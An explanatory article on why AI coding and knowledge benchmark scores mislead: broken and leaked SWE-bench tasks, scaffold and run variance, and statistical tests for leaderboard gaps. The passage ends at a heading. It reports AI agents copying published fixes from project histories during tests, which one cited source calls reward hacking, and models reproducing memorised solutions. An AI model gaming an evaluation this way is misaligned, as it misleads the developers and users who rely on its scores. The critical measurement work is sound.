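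The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. A model could score higher than that by guessing the missing detail in some of the 82 tasks.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. The audit was also likely to miss the opposite fault, tests so weak that they accept a wrong patch, because models usually pass such tasks.

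### What three models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a correct guess that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the real fix and could adapt its questions. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI published one example per model, and some are more convincing than others:

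- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, described the bug (a username check that accepts a trailing line break) and reproduced both changed lines of the fix.
- GPT-5.2, given part of an issue's title, named the right method and the new condition, including a check on the password that the title doesn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, where it would block some valid logins.
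- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it that the fix removed. Any model working on the task could read those lines in the old code, so the example shows memory of the project more clearly than memory of the solution.

The examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of this material. They don't show how many points this added to the models' scores, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could reproduce.

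Remembering the original fix is especially useful on tasks with faulty tests. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't state, a model that understands the issue will probably still fail unless it remembers the fix. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, but a small lead near the top of the table could easily come from memory.

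The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. That is possible, but OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model.

### Benchmark tasks and matched controls

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues tested whether models do better on the benchmark's tasks than on similar ones. They paired each of 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a bug fix from the same project that isn't in SWE-bench. The two fixes in a pair were similar in date, size and length of description. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the issue, not the code, and asked them to name up to three files that the fix changed.

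About 30% of the issues named such a file outright. The researchers dropped every pair containing one of these issues, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 64% and 57%. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive. With this much noise, an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap would require about 350 pairs.

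Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret. The controls were public too, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the gap too small. OpenAI's engineers had also selected tasks with clear descriptions, which could make it too large. A second experiment tested whether the models could reproduce key lines of the fix, but Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion from it because the scoring program missed four of the five answers that human readers had judged to contain those lines.

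They also examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents (models that use tools over many steps). They looked at three routes for a leak: the training data, searches during the test, and testing software that exposes answers. They could not fully rule out any route for any of the nine. In four set-ups, they confirmed that the software had leaked information. They didn't re-score the agents, so the paper doesn't show how much the leaks changed the rankings.

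### SWE-bench Pro, recommended in February and rejected in July

In place of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Protection against leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Copyleft licences |
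| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Copyleft licences, unpublished tasks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' projects | Private code |

Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share it on the same terms, which may deter companies from training on it. But the code is still online, and even in the held-out set, the fixes are public and only the choice of tasks is secret. The deterrent doesn't seem to have fully worked. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic flagged some of the benchmark's tasks when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

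Models that scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified solved only about 23% of the new benchmark's public set when it appeared. That drop doesn't measure leakage, because the new tasks are much harder. Their reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

Comparing the public and commercial sets is somewhat more informative. Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. With 276 commercial tasks, Claude's drop could be chance, but GPT-5's is about three standard errors. The startups' code may also be harder to work with, which could explain part of the drops.

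OpenAI notes that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scale Labs gives GPT-5 a score of 23.3% in the text and 41.8% in the table. The higher score used high reasoning effort, and the lower one probably came from medium effort and tighter limits on steps and cost. A change of settings, rather than progress, could therefore account for 18.5 points of the 57-point rise.

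OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the public set, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one and a researcher made the final judgement, while five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set was broken.

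Models can still pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, a model could have guessed the missing requirement, memorized the fix or looked it up.

### Finding the fix during the test

An agent with web access may find the published fix during the test, even if the fix was never in its training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

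Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect for Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. When the models couldn't access published fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in other programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with the usual access and 4.5 points lower without it.

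A model that copies a fix might also have been able to write one. By Jain's count, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, about 400 tasks, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks with the web blocked. Blocking the web can also remove documentation that a programmer would normally use, which may explain part of the drop.

### 480 tasks repaired or removed

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a revised public set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391. More than half of the repairs fixed the grading set-up or the test environment, and most of the others added requirements that the tests had checked but the instructions had left out. For example, one test expected a program to list an app as "Sample", while the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No model had solved this task in the earlier tests,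 but all five systems did once the instructions were clear. For each repair that followed from the audits, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new text, and the repair counted only if the patch passed.

During the new test, agents can reach only the model. The harness then applies each agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project, so changes the agent made elsewhere on the machine can't affect the grade.

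Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. Comparing these scores with the old 80.3% can't separate the effects of three changes: the tasks were repaired, which should raise scores; web access was blocked, which should lower them; and the models are newer. Even under the new rules, the models could have memorised the fixes, which are older than they are.

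To widen the differences between models' scores, Dan and colleagues also report results on 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They counted a task as hard if at least two of five model families had failed it. This method includes some tasks that models failed by chance, so any model whose score comes from the runs used to choose the tasks would probably do better in a new run.

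### What the agent's software and machine add

To work on a repository, a model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose ten runs of Qwen3-32B appeared earlier, tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger model from Mistral. The table gives averages over ten runs.

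| Model | R2E-Gym, sampled | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | nano-agent, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% | 35.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 22.3% | 16.4% |

With sampling in R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train it, DeepSWE-preview was level with Devstral-2. At temperature 0 in the other scaffold, it was 43 points behind. At temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, it scored about four standard errors below Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from.

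Even with a fixed scaffold, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and temperature 0 didn't narrow the range. An agent reads the result of each command before choosing the next, so a small difference can change its later commands. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

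An average can hide many such reversals. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of GPT-4 on a smaller SWE-bench set. GPT-4 scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each run, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across the six runs.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the revised SWE-bench Pro. Two models' scores varied by less than 2 points, though scores above 95% left little room for variation. The third model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

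Limits on time and memory also affect scores. On the same tasks, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, and 13 of those failed, which is over a third of all its failures. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agentic coding, with six allocations of computing resources and found a 6-point gap in scores between the largest and the smallest. Extra capacity mainly prevented crashes up to three times the specified resources, and beyond that it helped agents solve tasks they had failed before.

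Technical problems can also reduce the number of tasks in a test run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what hidden details the tests require, what the evaluators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the table would include a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all.

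The second score is the most useful part of the proposal. OpenAI published the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that were faulty but, as Ganhotra notes, did not identify them, so nobody else could exclude those tasks and recalculate a ranking. A list of task IDs would have made that possible.

Audits take a lot of time and don't always agree. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each. In OpenAI's audit, the two reviews differed by 49 tasks. An audit trail should include the reviewers' disagreements and cover some tasks that models pass, since weak tests and leaked answers are more likely to show up there. Publishing a private test's hidden requirements would create a new leak, so an outside auditor could check the tasks and publish only the totals. For agents, the trail should also record the scaffold, the time and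 memory limits, the web access and the number of runs, because each of these can change a score by more than the gap between adjacent entries in a table.

Internal benchmarks need the same scrutiny, as a disclosure by Cursor shows. According to Epoch AI, Cursor takes the tasks for its benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions in its editor. Jain cites its use of non-public code as a reason to prefer it. On July 8, 2026, Cursor launched Grok 4.5 with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which had acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed in a footnote that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

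Cursor said the size of the effect was unclear, left the score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. However, a caption on Cursor's product page listed CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results. Cursor has since updated the benchmark and reports 48.6% for the later Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1. Auditing that score would require knowing how many of the new tasks involve code from the leaked snapshot.

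## Testing whether a gap between two models is real

A gap between two models may be due to chance, even on a benchmark with sound questions. In July 2026, Chandrahas checked the gaps in a table from the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 models. The table lists nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

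### Nine models and 36 comparisons

The Llama 3 report gives only totals, so Chandrahas rebuilt a list of scores for each model, with a one for each correct answer and a zero for each wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list, for an accuracy of 89.9%, has 12,624 ones and 1,418 zeros. To compare two models, the evalci software mixes their 28,084 scores and splits them at random into two groups, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these splits in which the gap between the groups is at least as large as the published gap between the models. By convention, a gap is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

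Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 would still flag an average of 1.8 pairs as different. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold for every pair to 0.05/36, or 0.0014. Chandrahas used Holm's version, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both versions limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but Holm's misses fewer real gaps. The adjusted p-values below include the correction, so their threshold is 0.05.

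| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | 2.2 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | 0.0036 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 0.0036 |
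| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |

The three gaps at 0.065 narrowly miss significance. A normal approximation from the published accuracies gives them uncorrected p-values of 0.017 to 0.029, so each would be significant on its own. They would also be significant under evalci's alternative Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps rather than the chance of any false alarm.

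The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Someone who searches the table for gaps to report needs one, but someone who chose a single pair before seeing the table doesn't. Corrections change little when most gaps are large. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, 55 of 78 pairs of systems differed significantly at the 0.01 level, and 48 still did after a Bonferroni correction.

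### The same table with 14 or 90 disagreements

Chandrahas's test treats the models as if they had answered different questions, because the table doesn't show which questions each one got right. That information can decide the result. Suppose two models score 85% and 87% on the same 500 questions, so one leads by ten correct answers. The published table would be the same in both of these cases:

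| | 14 disagreements | 90 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 87% model is right | 12 | 50 |
| Only the 85% model is right | 2 | 40 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.74 points | 1.90 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.5 to 3.5 points | −1.7 to 5.7 points |
| p-value (exact McNemar test) | 0.013 | 0.34 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains. Fourteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only 1.3% of the time, while 90 tosses give one at least as uneven as 50 to 40 about a third of the time. A ten-question lead is significant at the 5% level with 20 disagreements (15 to 5) but not with 22 (16 to 6).

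The standard error comes from the paired differences. Let dᵢ be the second model's score on question i minus the first model's, so dᵢ is 1, 0 or −1, and let d̄ be the average. Then

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

Miller recommends this formula whenever two models answer the same questions, and gives an equivalent one:

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B ),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. With r = 0, the example has a standard error of 2.2 points. The correlation is about 0.25 with 90 disagreements and 0.89 with 14.

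*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares pairs of models from the top ten on an older leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The top model, calme-3.2-78b, led calme-3.1-78b by 1.2 points, and the two disagreed on 364 questions. Reflection-70B led Arcee-Blitz by 1.9 points, but they disagreed on 3,134. The smaller lead is 7.5 standard errors, while the larger one is only 4.0.

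On 40 other comparisons, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. If pairing helped as much on MMLU, all three doubtful gaps in the Llama 3 table would be clearly significant. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound on the number of doubtful gaps, though this assumes the questions are independent.

A reader who has only the published accuracies can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. The standard error of the gap between two models is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For a model that scores 85% on 500 questions, that error is 1.6 points, so a lead would need to be at least 3.1 points to be statistically significant. The standard error of the gap can be much smaller for closely related models, such as the two calme models.

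Current models can be just as hard to separate. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 legal research questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%, with their disagreements split 52 to 39 (p = 0.17). Of the 12 gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, only those of 7.3 and 5.3 points were significant. With Holm's correction for 12 tests, only the 7.3-point gap would remain significant. They conclude that the results support tiers of models but not a strict order.

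### Questions that share a passage

Questions about the same text tend to be right or wrong together, like the variants of one arithmetic template. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over passages of [ Σ over questions in the passage of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² ).

Suppose the 500 questions in the example belong to 50 passages with ten questions each. If the 12 wins come from two passages, six from each, and the two losses come from two others, one from each, the standard error rises from 0.74 points to 1.70, and the 2-point lead is no longer significant. If all 14 disagreements fall in different passages, the standard error hardly changes.

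For single scores, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, and by 88% on MGSM, which translates each of 250 arithmetic problems into several languages.

It isn't always clear what counts as a cluster. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz shrank from 4.0 standard errors to about 1.6, because the lead varied a lot between subjects. Clustering by subject is right for claiming that the lead would carry over to other subjects, but it overstates the error for new questions from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions. Qiu shows the difference on MATH-500, grouping the problems by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time when each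 test drew on a random selection of groups, but 99% of the time when the mix of groups was fixed.

Clustered methods also need many clusters. Qiu drew 40-task tests from SWE-bench Verified and computed intervals by resampling whole repositories. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories. They never contained it when the tasks came from one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

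Earlier results can fill that gap. Qiu estimated ρ, the correlation between results on tasks from the same source, from ten earlier submissions, and multiplied the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per source. This raised the coverage to 94% or 95%. For tasks from the same repository, ρ was only about 0.04, but with 20 tasks per repository, that still widens the interval by about 30%. For variants of one arithmetic template, ρ was 0.74.

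### How many questions a gap needs

A gap that isn't significant may still be real, because the test may have been too small to detect it. The chance of detecting a real gap of a given size is the test's power. For a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%, Miller's formula gives the number of questions as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the gap to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' chances of success. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single attempt by each model, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the runs add no noise, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. If each model's attempts have a variance of 1/6, the test needs about 3,900 questions with one run per model and 1,260 with ten.

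With one run per model, the sum in brackets is approximately the share of questions on which the models disagree. The table gives rounded results:

| Gap to detect | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 questions | 7,800 questions | 19,600 questions |
| 2 points | 970 questions | 1,950 questions | 4,900 questions |
| 4 points | 240 questions | 480 questions | 1,220 questions |

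Models with neighbouring ranks on Legal Research Bench typically disagreed on about 22% of the 413 questions, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.5 points or more. Comparisons within a single area of law are much weaker. Immigration has 22 questions, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more there, and a change of leader may be due to chance. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language because each language has only about 26 questions.

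Some common calculators, including G\*Power, give the number of questions per model for an unpaired test. Kotawala warns that multiplying that number by 1 − r to allow for pairing can give about half as many questions as the test needs. In one example, it gives 515 when the correct number is 1,028. Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

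Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro are "unresolved" by Kotawala's standard, meaning that a test of that size would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. This standard is stricter than ordinary significance, so one of the four gaps counts as unresolved even though its p-value is 0.008.

### More runs, but not a lower temperature

Repeated runs often help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. A paired test removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, because a hard question usually lowers both models' scores, but the randomness in each model's answers remains. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the questions do after pairing. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one.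 Averaging many runs in a paired test lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller recommends adding runs until their share of the variance is small compared with the questions' share. The evaluator should average each question's scores, then compute the standard error across questions. If the model answers with a single token, the evaluator can skip the runs and use the probability of the correct token as the score.

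A standard error from single attempts already includes the variation between runs, as the variance formula at the start shows. Drozdov and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that their error bars leave out this variation because they ran each model once.

Lowering the temperature can turn run noise into question noise, as in Miller's true/false example, so it is not a substitute for more runs. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this. Run noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

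### Small benchmarks and Bayesian intervals

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues object that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 3 to 100 questions, the normal intervals were too narrow for single scores, gaps between models and clustered questions. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals went past 100% and others had zero width. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores, have the same weakness, since resampling a set of all-correct answers gives only perfect scores.

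For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval as an alternative to the Wilson interval. Before any answers are counted, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely. After s correct answers out of n, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. To compare two models, the evaluator draws thousands of accuracies from each model's distribution and subtracts the second model's from the first's. The share of positive differences is the probability that the first model is better, which is easier to interpret than a p-value.

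For the scores of 85% and 87%, this unpaired calculation gives an 82% probability that the higher-scoring model is better. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a paired version that estimates the correlation between the models. A simpler paired calculation uses only the disagreements and starts by treating every share of wins as equally likely. It gives a probability of 99.6% for the 12-to-2 split and 85% for the 50-to-40 split.

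Exact methods also avoid the normal approximation. The Clopper–Pearson interval for one score and Fisher's exact test for two unpaired scores guarantee at least the stated coverage, but their intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For clustered questions in the simulations, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster had the right coverage at every size.

A Bayesian interval depends on its starting assumptions, and it is rarely realistic to treat every accuracy as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with models that were mostly strong or mostly weak. The Bayesian intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as intervals based on the normal approximation.

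Their objection matters much less for the 500-question example. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, a mix of five exact and approximate paired tests all had false-alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%.

### What an interval leaves out

All these intervals describe how a gap would vary with new questions and new runs if everything else stayed the same. They can't detect a leak. By the formula for memorised answers, a model that can solve 85% of the questions by itself reaches 87% if it has memorised the answers to 13% of them. The 12-to-2 split would still have a p-value of 0.013, and adding more leaked questions would make the p-value smaller. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its test data from developers to prevent such inflated scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

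The interval also leaves out any bias from the prompt or the harness. Chandrahas points out that the Llama 3 report doesn't disclose whether all nine MMLU scores came from one harness or some came from the developers' own reports. The standard errors of the three doubtful gaps are about half a point or less, so a difference in prompts that shifted a gap by one point would matter more than the chance variation the test measures.

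Wrong answer keys and unreliable judges can also change the measured gap between two models. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 judges whether each answer meets every requirement. It agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 86.7% of the answers they checked. Random errors mostly make gaps look smaller. If a judge reversed 10% of its grades at random, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 4 on average. Errors that favour one model are more serious. Drozdov and colleagues rule out the possibility that judges are lenient towards their own model family, because each judge agreed least with the lawyers on models from its own developer. But low agreement doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient with those models.

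Results from many models can help find bad questions. NIST describes a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. It can also give narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. On GPQA Diamond, the difficulties estimated from 22 models were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. A question that is much harder than expected may have a wrong answer key, but people have to check, because a very hard question with a correct key produces the same pattern of scores.

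## Leaderboards that repeat runs and renew questions

A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, preferably from several runs, and questions that neither model has trained on. Developers rarely publish all of this, so several organisations run the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the methods behind the company's index of nine tests. Epoch AI publishes results for each test on its benchmarking hub. *MathArena* tests models on mathematics competitions that have just taken place.

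| | Artificial Analysis, index 5.0.1 | Epoch AI | *MathArena* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per question | 1, 3 or 5, depending on the test | 16 or 8 for most models | 4 by default |
| Temperature | Differed between models in version 4.0 | The default of each model's API | Set separately for each model |
| Harness | Stirrup, mini-swe-agent and others | Inspect | Its own |
| Main protection against leaks | Private tests for 60% of the index | Logs closed to bots; most FrontierMath questions unpublished | New competitions |

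All three run the models themselves, though Epoch AI's hub also lists outside results, whose methods Epoch AI knows less well. None uses the same temperature for every model. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index used identical prompts for all models but different temperature and reasoning settings.

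Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of AIME problems, and eight times on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. Its charts show one standard error on either side of the mean. This range covers the true value about 68% of the time, rather than 95%, so two models' scores can easily differ by chance even when their ranges just fail to overlap. The range also reflects chance in which questions are in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, plus or minus 3 points, and noise between runs could account for at most 0.9 points after 16 runs.

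Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond test gives no credit unless the answer has the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, although guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI publishes logs of most of its runs, so readers can see that the low score was due to answer formatting.

### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis uses fewer runs per question, and saves them for the smaller tests:

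| Test | Questions | Runs | Weight in the index | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
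| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (facts and guessing) | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

Half of the index comes from four tests with 40 to 132 tasks each. For a model that scores 50% on every test except AA-Briefcase, which is scored differently, the other eight tests alone give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points if all the variation comes from the choice of questions, or 1.2 if half of it comes from the runs. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two models has about the same standard error, so a lead should be at least twice that, or 2.4 to 3 points, to count as evidence of better general ability. The top three models on version 4.0, which used a different set of tests, scored 51, 49 and 48.

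Artificial Analysis has removed several tests discussed in earlier sections from its index. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, because the leading models had largely mastered them. Version 4.1.1 still included GPQA Diamond, but Artificial Analysis now lists it as a legacy test, along with MATH-500. Replacing tests is harder than dropping them, and Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

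Artificial Analysis also removes individual questions. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, it cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some others and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable.

The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the 70 problems, which seven leading models had all solved in all five attempts. Removing them makes the gaps between those models look larger but no more certain. Each model loses exactly 30 correct answers, so a one-problem lead grows from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, and its standard error grows by nearly the same factor. A weaker model that failed some of the removed problems benefits because those failures no longer count.

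Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with panels of three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and assigns each check or comparison to one of the three. If judges favour models from their own family, only models from those three developers would benefit, each in about a third of its judgements. The panel makes comparisons between the three developers fairer, but it could still put models from other developers, such as Chinese or European ones, at a disadvantage.

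### New questions and date cut-offs

MathArena tests models as soon as a competition releases its problems, so the problems can't be in the training data of existing models. Its developers report strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024. When they wrote their paper, they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Stanford AIMS's *MathArena* page now lists 1,734 items and 104 test subjects, and provides the results for each item, which a paired comparison requires.

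A single competition is still a small test. The small reasoning model that scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 had a standard error of 8.3 points after one run. MathArena's four runs would lower it to 7.1 points, and combining six competitions of 30 similar problems each would lower it further to 2.9.

New questions protect against leaks only until later models train on them. AIME 2025 was new to a model from January 2025, but a model from late 2026 has probably trained on pages that discuss it, which would give it an advantage over the older model in the same column. A leaderboard can avoid this by comparing models only on competitions held after the newest of them came out.

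LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem was first published, so an evaluator can count only the problems published after a model's training data ends. The evaluator has to trust the developer's cut-off date, which may apply to the main training text but not to the data used for later fine-tuning. Two models with different cut-offs are also tested on different questions unless the evaluator uses the later date for both, which leaves fewer questions. A recent problem can also be a close variant of an old one.

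Software can write new questions faster than people can. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, describe AntiLeakBench, which builds questions from facts that changed after a model was trained. They object that such questions soon enter the next models' training data, and that a constantly changing test makes progress hard to track. Running older models on the new questions solves the second problem, as long as those models are still available.

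### Private tests

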